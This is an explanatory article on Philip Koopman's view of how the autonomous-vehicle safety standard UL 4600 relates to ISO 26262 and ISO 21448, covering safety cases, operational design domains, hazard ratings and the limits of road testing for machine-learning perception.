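# Philip Koopman on how UL 4600 relates to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF)

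## The three standards and Koopman's part in writing UL 4600

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are safety standards for road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issues the first two, and UL Standards & Engagement, an American non-profit formerly named Underwriters Laboratories, issues the third. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the original proposal for UL 4600. He considers the two ISO standards useful but says a company that has followed both has still not shown that a driverless car is acceptably safe.

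A self-driving car might hit a pedestrian because a sensor went dead or a brake controller crashed. Or every part might have worked, but the software wasn't good enough to handle the scene, such as a person pushing a cart across the road at dusk. Or the car might have strayed onto a street its makers never meant it to use, such as a half-repaved one with no lane markings, and nobody had asked who would keep it off that street. In an ordinary car, the driver does that job without anyone having to write it down. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) lists this among the problems peculiar to autonomous systems, asking who or what deals with a departure from the intended environment and who or what prevents misuse.

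Roughly, ISO 26262 covers parts that fail, and ISO 21448 covers functions that aren't good enough. UL 4600 is meant to cover both, as well as who is responsible for keeping the car off streets where it shouldn't drive. The division isn't exact, since ISO 21448 also covers some kinds of misuse.

### What each standard is for

ISO 26262 is the standard for functional safety, which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It gives carmakers and their suppliers technical and process requirements that are stricter or looser depending on each hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level. ISO (2011) published the first edition in November of that year, covering production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, from ISO (2018), covers series-production road vehicles in general, except mopeds. The standard's scope excludes nominal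 performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken, and the draft of the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles: Functional safety*, keeps this exclusion. It matters a good deal for self-driving cars because engineers can usually write down what a brake controller should do, but mostly can't do the same for software that has to recognise pedestrians. The second ISO standard, ISO 21448, addresses this problem.

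ISO 21448, *Road vehicles: Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, meaning that a function is badly specified or not capable enough. It covers functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to know what is happening around the vehicle. It excludes cybersecurity threats, deliberate abuse of a feature, and faults that fall under ISO 26262. The same ISO subcommittee looks after both standards, so the division between them seems deliberate.

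The date of any remark about SOTIF matters because two rather different documents have carried the number 21448. The first, from ISO (2019), was a 54-page preliminary specification intended for emergency braking and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of the SAE scale, which the industry uses to classify driving automation. A human still supervises at level 2, but nobody needs to at levels 4 and 5. The specification allowed for use at levels above 2, with a warning that additional measures might be necessary. The full standard of June 2022 has 181 pages and covers levels 1 to 5, and ISO has withdrawn the 2019 text. UL 4600 had already reached its second edition by June 2022, so Koopman and his colleagues began their work alongside a SOTIF document written mainly for cars with drivers.

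UL 4600, whose full title is *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, covers vehicles that operate with no human supervision. It requires the developer to produce an organised argument that the vehicle is safe. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman said, "We're not standardizing the product," and explained that they were standardising the safety case. When the first edition came out, Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated that it defines no pass/fail criteria and sets no acceptable level of risk. It does not prescribe any technology either, so a developer may use lidar or do without it. Most of the document consists of things the safety argument should consider, which the standard calls prompt elements. The Mobility Engineering article's examples range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to spotting black tyre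 tread on fresh black asphalt.

Compliance is voluntary. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the United States has no mandatory federal regulations specifically for autonomous vehicles, though some states have their own requirements.

Because UL 4600 is restricted to unsupervised driving, it covers only part of what happens when a car hands control to a person. If a car is supposed to give its driver ten seconds' warning and gives less, UL 4600 covers that failure. UL (2023) explicitly excludes the question of whether ten seconds is enough for a person to take over safely, along with the driver's alertness and competence. A company whose safety argument relies on a human supervisor therefore needs something besides UL 4600 for that part of the argument.

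### Safety case, item and operational design domain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The idea is older than self-driving cars. In 2020, Koopman drew a comparison with medical devices such as infusion pumps, where a standard of this kind helps ensure that nobody overlooks a known hazard. The argument starts from a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each is small enough for evidence to support it. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) describes a simple example Koopman used in a June 2023 webinar. To support the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians, a developer might claim that it steers around the pedestrians it detects, and that it stops if it can't. Test results could support either claim. But both assume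 that the vehicle has detected the pedestrian, so a careful reader of the safety case would want a third claim about detection, with its own evidence.

Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "acceptably" in the definition refers to a rate of loss that is acceptably low but not zero. UL 4600 gives no figure for that rate. Its scope text lists the risk society should accept among the legal and policy matters outside the standard, so two developers could follow UL 4600 faithfully and aim at different levels of safety.

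In UL 4600, the thing whose safety the developer argues for is called the item, and it includes more than the car. The catalogue text of the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), describes it as a vehicle plus all other support contributing to safety. If a cloud service plans the route, the service is part of the item. So are infrastructure and support processes on which safety depends, and a platoon of trucks can count as one item. The developer's safety argument therefore has to cover a maintenance depot or a map supplier if the car would be unsafe without them.

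The operational design domain, or ODD, is the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as the roads, weather and speeds. Developers use it to keep the problem manageable, so a company whose system can't yet handle snow can exclude snow. UL 4600 allows this, but the company must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk, because snow can fall in the middle of a trip even when none is forecast. In the example in UL's scope text, the developer argues that the car can end its trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. Stopping in a lane is itself somewhat dangerous, so the developer must also show, with evidence, that snow is rare enough in that location for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk.

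The same text gives an example much like the half-repaved street. A developer excludes unpaved roads without lane markings and relies on maps and geofencing (a software boundary on where the car may go) to keep the car away from them. The argument also has to cover roads being repaved, which have temporarily lost their markings but still carry traffic. Someone has to find out about those roads quickly and keep the car off them. This involves map-making and operations as much as the car, and it is hard to see where it would come up if the item were only the vehicle.

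### How UL 4600 came about

UL 4600 grew out of an Underwriters Laboratories event on 26 April 2018. A month earlier, a prototype self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. Mike Wagner spoke at the event on the state of the industry. He was chief executive of Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh safety company he had co-founded with Koopman. Afterwards Deborah Prince, who managed standards programmes at Underwriters Laboratories, began talking to Wagner about writing a standard, and by March 2019 there was a draft.

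The reasoning behind that draft is in a short paper that Koopman wrote with Wagner, Uma Ferrell and Frank Fratrik for a workshop in Turku, Finland, in September 2019. *A Safety Standard Approach for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues, 2019) starts from the view that traditional software safety standards fit fully autonomous vehicles badly, in both content and general approach. It proposes a standard that sets out what an overarching safety case has to cover. Because the technology and people's experience with it will keep changing, the paper calls for feedback paths so that both the safety case and the standard can change too. It also calls for an external assessment process, partly to capture lessons learned and partly for transparency.

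The published standard did not go quite that far. Koopman (2021), in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, explains that UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor may work for the same company, and the developer need not show the technical content of the safety case to the public or any third party. These limits may well have been necessary to get companies to use a voluntary standard, but they let outsiders see much less than the word "transparency" in the 2019 paper suggests.

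A panel of 31 experts voted on the text after interested parties submitted hundreds of comments. Its members came from developers such as Argo AI and Aurora, from Intel, Nissan and the insurer Liberty Mutual, and from the Center for Auto Safety and the US Department of Transportation. Uber's head of safety, Nat Beuse, was among the first to join, and the company had already published its own safety case framework in July 2019. Underwriters Laboratories issued the 281-page first edition on 1 April 2020.

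The second edition followed on 15 March 2022. It required the independent assessor to examine the technical substance of the safety case as well as its form, and it revised the requirements on sensors, object tracking, and getting in and out of the vehicle safely. The panel had been considering a separate standard for trucks, UL 4600-2. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, members decided that trucks and cars did not differ enough to justify one. Instead, the third edition of 17 March 2023 brought trucks into the main standard by adding examples. It also added material on what happens after a crash, including how emergency responders can safely handle a damaged vehicle.

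None of the three standards has a newer edition as of early December 2026, though ISO is revising both of its own. The American National Standards Institute's shop lists the third edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is also still current. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 of its successor on 14 October 2026, so voting will run into January. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) had predicted no release before 2027. The revision of ISO 21448 is further behind, since ISO began studying a working draft only in July 2026. Koopman's criticisms therefore still apply to the current editions, but some may need reassessing within a year or two.

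### Koopman's interest in the comparison

When Koopman compares UL 4600 with the ISO standards, he is comparing his own work with other people's. He was the lead technical contributor to the first edition and a voting member of the panel that approved it. He was also chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, which developed the standard in partnership with Underwriters Laboratories. In his 2021 answers he wrote that he had no formal relationship with Underwriters Laboratories beyond his seat on the panel. That statement describes his personal position at the time, not his company's earlier partnership. He also sells a book on the standard, *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022).

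Koopman brings long experience to the comparison. In Jama Software's *A Conversation with the Originator of UL 4600*, he says he served on submarines, designed chips and worked on elevators and car equipment before joining Carnegie Mellon, where he became the safety specialist for an automated highway project in the mid-1990s. By his account, a Carnegie Mellon car had by then crossed the United States steering itself 98 per cent of the way, and the field has been working on the other 2 per cent since.

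Koopman's part in writing UL 4600 probably does little to weaken his narrow claim that each ISO standard leaves something out, since anyone can check the exclusions stated in the standards' scope texts. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), an engineering paper from the professional body SAE, also describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 together as insufficient for levels 3 to 5, and turns to UL 4600 and a newer ISO document, ISO 5083, to close the gap. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) question the field's basic vocabulary as well, arguing that the terms in industry safety standards still carry assumptions from vehicles under human supervision.

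Koopman's interest in UL 4600 matters more for the further claim that it supplies what the ISO standards leave out. The exclusions in the ISO texts can't establish that, and UL 4600's own scope statement is more cautious than some of its advocates. It describes the requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and design teams are expected to add to the lists.

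## What ISO 26262 covers and where Koopman says it falls short

### Safety as freedom from malfunction

Koopman's claim that ISO 26262 leaves something out starts with the standard's definitions, which he and Widen set out from the 2018 edition. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury or damage to people. These definitions could cover almost any way a car might hurt someone, but the standard defines a "hazard" more narrowly, as a potential source of harm arising from malfunctioning behaviour. Such behaviour is a failure or unintended behaviour of the item with respect to its design intent (what its designers meant it to do).

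Under ISO 26262, a danger counts as a hazard only if the item behaves differently from what its designers intended. Koopman and Widen conclude that this approach implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent, including any safety measures in the design. This is mostly sensible for a brake controller, since a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing a foolish design choice.

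ISO 26262 works less well for software that drives. In one of the incidents Koopman and Widen list, the makers of a driving automation system programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which is illegal and led to a safety recall. The software was doing what its designers intended, so an analysis confined to malfunctions would have missed the problem. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane because it can't handle the scene is also behaving as designed, even if it is blocking a fire engine.

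Koopman and Widen considered closing the gap in ISO 26262 by stretching existing terms such as "design intent", but rejected the idea. Under a broad reading, if the designers intend the car to obey the law and avoid hitting people, every failure to do so is a malfunction. However, a company that mainly wants to comply has a strong incentive to choose whichever reading costs least. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a set of slides from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, lends this some support, reporting "tick box" mentalities among users of ISO 26262 after nearly twenty years of experience with it. Even if everyone agreed to call a missed pedestrian a malfunction, the standard's methods for preventing malfunctions depend on written requirements, which a trained network mostly doesn't have.

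### Written requirements and trained networks

ISO 26262 is based on the V-model, a common way of organising engineering work. Going down the left side of the V, engineers turn safety goals into system requirements, then hardware and software requirements, and finally detailed designs and code. Going up the right side, they test each level against the matching requirement or design. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises what developers need for software: written safety requirements, verification of individual units, integration checks and tests of the embedded software. The aim is that anyone can trace a piece of code back to the hazard it helps to control.

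Koopman and Wagner (2016) argue in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the training data serve as the requirements in a system based on machine learning. To make a pedestrian detector, engineers collect labelled examples and adjust the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so testers have no description to test against, and it is hard to know whether the examples are complete. If a moderately rare case is missing, the network may handle it unexpectedly. Human judgement about which cases are "almost the same" is a poor guide. The slides show a picture of a bus that a network stops recognising as a bus after a change so slight that it had to be magnified.

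In a more ordinary example from Koopman and Widen, a network trained on too few people in yellow clothing might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. The car could then hit the worker even though the processor works, the code has no bugs, and the weights are exactly those that training produced. It isn't clear that anything has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 would call the problem a functional insufficiency.

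A training set can't serve as the specification, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. A specification covers a potentially infinite range of inputs, whereas a training set is a finite collection of examples that may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may contain few of them. Conditions on the road may also change from those in the data.

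Salay and Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo, also estimated how much of the standard's software part would still apply. They gave each verification or testing method a weight of 1 if ISO 26262 recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it. They then divided the weight of the methods that would still apply by the total weight, and averaged the result over the four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels. With no specification but a model that people can read, about half of verification and half of testing still applied. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, 97 per cent of testing still applied, but only 26 per cent of verification did.

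A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification and half of the testing would remain. The weights are crude, since a "highly recommended" method doesn't necessarily prevent twice as many accidents as a "recommended" one. The estimate also predates the second edition by a few months. Still, the losses are so large that different weights probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

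Road testing can't easily make up for the loss. Koopman and Wagner gave the example of New York's 13,437 medallion taxis, which drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes causing death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. If such crashes happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in t miles is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that a self-driving fleet is at least as good as the taxis, a developer needs that probability to be 0.05 at the taxis' crash rate. This takes about 401 million miles without a serious crash, roughly three times the taxis' average of 134 million miles per crash. Koopman and Wagner called even such test lengths optimistic. If the developer retrains the network partway through, the earlier miles may also no longer count.

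### Rating a hazard when nobody is driving

In the concept phase of ISO 26262, covered in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), engineers define the item, identify hazardous events and classify each one by severity, exposure and controllability. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe the classes in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive. Exposure, the probability of being in the relevant situation, runs from E1, very low, to E4, high. Controllability, how well the driver or others could avoid harm once the event begins, runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

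The three classes together give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A up to D. Events below A get the label QM, for quality management, which means that they carry no ASIL requirements. For the worst severity class, S3, the levels are:

| Exposure | C1, simply controllable | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult or uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
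| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

Suppose a steering fault makes a car drift out of its lane at motorway speed, and the engineers rate this S3 and E4. If a driver could easily nudge the wheel back, controllability is C1 and the hazard gets ASIL B. If correcting the drift is harder but drivers normally manage it, C2 gives ASIL C. If few could manage it, C3 gives ASIL D. The same pattern holds for the lower severities, and adding the three class numbers gives the ASIL: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D.

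Without a driver, the drift is just as dangerous and just as likely, but nobody is there to correct the steering. If the engineers respond by rating the event C3, it rises from ASIL B to ASIL D. Across the whole scheme, only three of the twelve combinations of severity S1 to S3 with exposure E1 to E4 receive an ASIL at C1, compared with nine at C3.

Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles. Rating everything C3 would mean more work and might not solve the problem, and the 2016 slides suggest why. Koopman and Wagner thought full autonomy might mean zero controllability, but they weren't sure. A passenger might have an emergency button but could be asleep, and an independent shutdown system might deserve some credit even though it isn't a person. They also wondered whether the scale needed a C4, presumably because C3 includes events that a driver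 would sometimes have managed to control. A pedestrian who can step back also has some control over the outcome, provided they can tell what the car is about to do.

A higher ASIL is also of limited help for perception software. Much of the extra rigour it requires consists of checking software against a specification, which the pedestrian detector still doesn't have.

Assuming that a driver is responsible can hide problems even in cars that have one, so a QM rating is weak evidence that a perception component is harmless. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. In their functional safety analysis, they considered the possibility that perception software would wrongly judge a road suitable and switch the feature on. They rated this QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. In their SOTIF analysis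 of the same feature, however, they found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2.

### Hazards one at a time

Koopman and Widen say that car companies usually identify hazards, analyse the risk of each, and reduce it until no individual hazard presents an unreasonable risk. They then deem the system safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require companies to work out the total risk or examine how the risks of unrelated hazards combine, though Koopman and Widen accept that some may do so anyway.

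An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose a driving system has 200 unrelated hazards, and its developer reduces each one to one serious crash per 10 billion miles. Each looks negligible, but together they would cause a serious crash every 50 million miles, more than two and a half times the rate of the New York taxis. HORIBA MIRA notes that an item was originally meant to be something like braking or steering. A developer may manage without a total when the item is that small and a human is driving. An automated driver has to cope with everything on the road, so its list of hazards is likely to be much longer.

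UL 4600 highly recommends summing risk over the whole item, but this is difficult to do from ASILs. An ASIL grades how carefully to do the work, and nobody can convert a set of ASILs into a crash rate. A developer would need a separate risk estimate for each hazard, and for rare events those estimates may be little better than guesses. Koopman's criticism seems right as a description of ISO 26262, but a company that accepts it still has to produce these estimates.

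### Proposals to extend the standard

Salay and Czarnecki proposed adapting the software part of ISO 26262, which would narrow the traceability gap. Their version adds a decision point on whether to use machine learning, requirements for the data set, and partial specifications. For example, an engineer who can't define a pedestrian can still specify that a person doesn't vanish between one video frame and the next. Developers could use such rules to train a network and to check the result. Salay and Czarnecki concede that the lack of a full specification may never be completely fixable. Their proposal concentrates on supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples.

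ISO has since taken up the problem in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, which tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. It includes a procedure for deriving safety requirements for a trained model. It also gives data sets their own life cycle, from requirements and design through verification to maintenance, so an engineer can at least trace a hazard to a requirement on the data. An annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, which suggests that Koopman and Wagner's 2016 complaint is no longer controversial.

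ISO/PAS 8800 does not set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, on the grounds that applications vary too much and the technology is changing too fast. Developers must instead build an assurance argument for their own project, which is close to Koopman's approach. But hazard and risk analysis are outside its scope, so it neither changes the controllability rating nor supplies the missing total. ISO already lists the document as due for revision. UL Solutions expects the next edition of ISO 26262 to tailor the software part to machine learning, which should bring some of this material into the main standard. HORIBA MIRA estimates that the new edition will be published in the last quarter of 2027.

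Engineers at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and elsewhere have proposed supplementing the controllability rating with two measures (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). Transferability is the car's ability to hand control to a backup system and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do before they have to commit to their own move.

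Transferability has four classes, ranging from T0 (seamless transfer) to T3 (no workable fallback). Shinde and colleagues compare the class claimed for the design with the class supported by tests under particular conditions. A truck designed to pull over reliably might be rated T1 by design, but only T2 on a road where the shoulder is often blocked and it has to stop in its lane. The developer must then qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck off such roads. If the gap is two classes or more, the claim is invalid unless the design or the operating conditions change.

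This gives a fairly direct answer to the 2016 question about taking credit for a shutdown system, and predictability covers the case of the pedestrian who needs to know when to step back. However, there is a risk of circularity because the ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must build safety measures such as the fallback. A team that used a good fallback to justify a lower ASIL might then build the fallback less carefully. The classes still need agreed thresholds, and because each one applies to a particular fault in particular conditions, they don't give a total risk either.

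### Where Koopman still wants ISO 26262

Koopman does not want developers to abandon ISO 26262. In the 2021 *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, he wrote that UL 4600 is a framework that other standards fit into, and that most teams will use either ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard. UL 4600 doesn't require either one by name, but developers still need some way to handle hardware failures and faults in conventional code.

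A self-driving car has many ordinary malfunctions that a perfect pedestrian detector would not prevent. Koopman and Wagner describe a project that fed robots combinations of valid and invalid data to see what broke. It found software that mishandled numbers, ran out of memory, accepted stale data or failed when the clock appeared to run backwards.

In 2016 they proposed a design that relied even more on conventional software. A machine-learning system would do the driving, while a separate monitor, written without machine learning, would be responsible for meeting all the safety requirements and would shut the system down if it detected an unsafe output or state. They had used this approach to stop an unmanned vehicle from going too fast. Engineers could write requirements for the monitor, trace them to tests and build it to a high ASIL in the usual way.

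A speed monitor needs little more than a reliable speed reading, but a monitor that stops the car from hitting pedestrians has to locate them, which may require machine learning. Building the pedestrian monitor to ASIL D would make its software less likely to crash or corrupt data, but it could still fail to detect someone at dusk.

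## What SOTIF adds and where Koopman says it falls short

ISO 21448 covers problems such as a pedestrian detector missing someone at dusk even though nothing has broken. In the introduction to its current edition, ISO (2022) states that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", and Koopman and Widen concluded much the same from the definitions. So nobody seems to dispute that ISO 26262 needs a companion standard, but Koopman and Widen question whether ISO 21448 is enough.

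### From insufficiency to accident

ISO's examples of functional insufficiencies include a car that can't process an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it, and a sensor with too short a range. Such weaknesses may do no harm for thousands of miles, until the car meets a triggering condition, a circumstance on the road that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

Suppose an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the software's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle on that road. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the scene, such as how closely a lorry is following. Engineers can interrupt this sequence at more than one point, for example by improving the software or by checking its output against radar before the car brakes.

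ISO 21448 took its definition of a hazard from ISO 26262 but replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". Under the new wording, a car that rolls through stop signs because its makers programmed it to could count as a hazard, since the specification itself can be insufficient.

The method also covers foreseeable misuse. In another of ISO's examples, a driver using a hands-free motorway system stops paying attention, the driver-monitoring camera does not detect this, and the car follows a wrong path. The camera and the road-sensing part of the system each have their own insufficiency and triggering condition. Harm occurs only if both conditions arise while the driver is inattentive.

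### The four scenario areas

Engineers sort driving scenarios into four areas by whether the scenarios are known and whether they are hazardous. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) numbers the areas and sets goals for three of them, and the 2022 edition keeps the scheme.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: keep or enlarge | Area 2: shrink by improving the function or restricting its use |
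| Unknown | Area 4: no action needed | Area 3: shrink by finding the scenarios |

The 2019 text gives an example of how a scenario can move between areas. A car's software detects a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because the speed is implausible for a pedestrian. This scenario is in Area 3 until somebody thinks of skateboards or encounters one in testing.

Engineers first describe what the function does, where people will use it and its known limitations. They list the ways the car could behave dangerously, such as failing to brake for a person, and judge the consequences without yet considering causes. They also decide how much risk to accept. In the 2022 edition, this acceptance criterion can be a rate drawn from traffic statistics, such as accidents per kilometre. A validation target then makes the criterion testable, for example by requiring an endurance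 run of a set number of hours with no hazardous behaviour.

Next, the engineers look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If an analyst asks what happens when a person moves faster than walking pace, the skateboarder scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. The developer can then modify the system or restrict its use. ISO's remedy here is a braking system whose sensing and processing are independent of the software that rejected the skateboarder. If tests show that the remedy works, the scenario moves to Area 1.

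Meanwhile, the developer uses long road tests, simulation and other experiments to search for scenarios that nobody has thought of. The developer then estimates the remaining risk and, if it is too high, modifies the function again and retests it.

### What the method gives machine learning

Engineers can use the SOTIF method on a trained network even if they can't write down what a pedestrian looks like. They can list situations involving pedestrians, set an acceptable rate of dangerous behaviour and measure how the car performs. If it performs badly, they can add training data or a different kind of sensor, or keep the car out of those situations. ISO 26262 offers little help here when nothing has malfunctioned. The SOTIF method also draws attention to components that fault analysis tends to miss, such as the QM-rated perception software that Abbaspour and colleagues examined.

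However, engineers can have a method for finding a network's weaknesses and still not know how to build one without them. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, complained that neither ISO 26262 nor the first version of ISO 21448 offered a way to make systems with machine-learning components safe. They also cited a project that had identified 1,470 hazards for computer vision algorithms. ISO has since named the insufficiencies of AI algorithms as part of the subject of ISO 21448:2022, and ISO/PAS 8800 has added guidance on data and trained models.

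### Surprises too rare to find

Koopman had doubts about finding hazards through testing before either version of ISO 21448 was published. In a June 2018 post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warned that test driving a car and fixing each failure might never make it acceptably safe if surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, each kind of surprise is very rare, but there are so many kinds that together they add up to a substantial risk.

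In an invented example, two developers each have a car that meets a hazard it can't handle once every 100,000 miles. One car faces ten types of these hazards, and the other faces 10,000. Both developers drive 10 million test miles, then perfectly fix every type they have seen.

| | Ten types | 10,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| How often the car meets each type | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
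| Rate before testing | One event per 100,000 miles | One event per 100,000 miles |
| Expected events during testing | 100 | 100 |
| Types found | Almost certainly all ten | About 100 |
| Rate after the fixes | Close to zero | One event per 101,000 miles |

If events happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of meeting a particular type within t miles is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average number of miles between encounters. That chance is 99.995 per cent for each common type (1 − e^(−10)) and just under 1 per cent for each rare one (1 − e^(−0.01)). The second developer therefore finds about 100 of the 10,000 rare types and lowers the rate by about 1 per cent. Halving the rate would take roughly 693 million miles.

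Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, reaches the same conclusion with larger numbers. He assumed one unsafe surprise per million miles and a billion miles of testing. If there are 100 types of surprise, the developer sees each about ten times. If there are 100,000, the developer sees only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

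The arithmetic is right, but it depends on strong assumptions. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide and offered no measurement of the tail. The calculation also assumes that each fix helps with only one type of hazard, but adding people in yellow raincoats to the training data might also help with people in yellow vests. In his June post, Koopman accepts that developers can generalise from what they see on the road to whole classes of unusual situations. Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, offers a method for this, using guidewords and a structured vocabulary to catalogue road hazards, including ones that test fleets seldom meet. ISO 21448 calls for analysis as well as driving, so the heavy-tail argument applies most strongly to developers who rely mostly on miles driven.

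Developers can also tell roughly which kind of tail they face from how often hazards recur in testing. In the invented example, the first developer sees each hazard about ten times, while the second sees hardly any hazard twice. If nearly every incident in a test programme is new, most of the risk probably comes from hazards the developer hasn't found yet.

### Acceptable risk at launch

Koopman's criticism of SOTIF has changed along with the standard. The 2019 version, aimed mainly at driver assistance, was in force when Koopman (2021) summed up SOTIF in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* as "Drive/Fix/Drive iteration with lots of testing". He doubted that this approach would support a safety argument for larger fleets, because brute-force iteration can deliver the first few "nines" of reliability (99 per cent, 99.9 per cent and so on) but not all of them.

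The 2022 edition addresses part of this. Besides extending the scope to fully automated driving, ISO added Clause 13, which covers the period after customers start using the function. It gives developers topics to monitor in the field and a process for evaluating and resolving the problems they find. In 2024, Koopman and Widen acknowledged that the standard allows for repeated improvement as new hazards emerge, but they still objected to its assumption that developers will achieve an absence of unreasonable risk by the initial release.

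The invented example suggests why they care about the release date. If the second developer launches a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year, the cars will encounter about 1,000 unhandled hazards in the first year. Monitoring will find these hazards far faster than the test programme did, but the public will be on the road when the cars encounter them.

A developer who applied ISO's 2022 method honestly, though, might never launch that fleet. An acceptance criterion can be an accident rate, which a developer can estimate without identifying every hazard behind it. One event per 101,000 miles would fail any sensible criterion if the events were serious. But measuring the rate of very rare, serious crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles, so at launch the developer will often be relying on a very uncertain judgement.

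That is hard to avoid under any standard, because someone has to decide the risk is acceptable before the first car goes out. Koopman and Widen want developers to treat this decision as provisional, and they credit UL 4600 with providing better tools for doing so, including Safety Performance Indicators. A staged launch would also help. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which a company limits early deployment and uses its record of safe operation to make cautious predictions about the next period. The company expands deployment only as those predictions improve.

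By June 2025, Koopman was also questioning the goal, the absence of unreasonable risk. He described this as meaning "not dangerous enough to be recalled" and compared it to calling food non-toxic when people want to know whether it is edible. He used ISO 26262 as the example on his slide, but ISO 21448 adopts the same definition, so the point applies to both.

Koopman's position on the tail has also hardened. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he argued that developers can't catch every edge case. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even if people find it common. He thinks that catching enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all. He also doubts that fixes always work, citing a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its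 robotaxis to stop for school buses. If fixes fail like this, the invented example's assumption of perfect fixes is too optimistic. His ten-year figure is a forecast, though, and his article has no more data on the shape of the tail than the 2018 slides did.

### Leaving the operational design domain undetected

Safety engineers have often left it to the person in charge to decide whether conditions are too bad to operate, as a pilot does with the weather. Koopman and Widen argue that when nobody is in charge, the car itself has to enforce the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) unless the developer gives someone else that job.

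Some limits are fairly easy to enforce. If engineers know that a system can't handle snow or heavy rain, they can give the car a way to detect those conditions and plan a response. ISO lists leaving the ODD as one of the events that may call for a fallback, which can end with the car in a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the side of the road.

Limits that the engineers don't know about are harder to handle. Koopman says his team found one in an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or in construction zones. Koopman and Widen's example of a construction worker in yellow involves the same weakness. Nobody wrote "no people in yellow" into the ODD, so the car has no check for that limit. The network may label the worker as a road sign with high confidence, and then nothing triggers the fallback.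 Even a car that recognised the worker as a person might not recognise that the worker was directing traffic.

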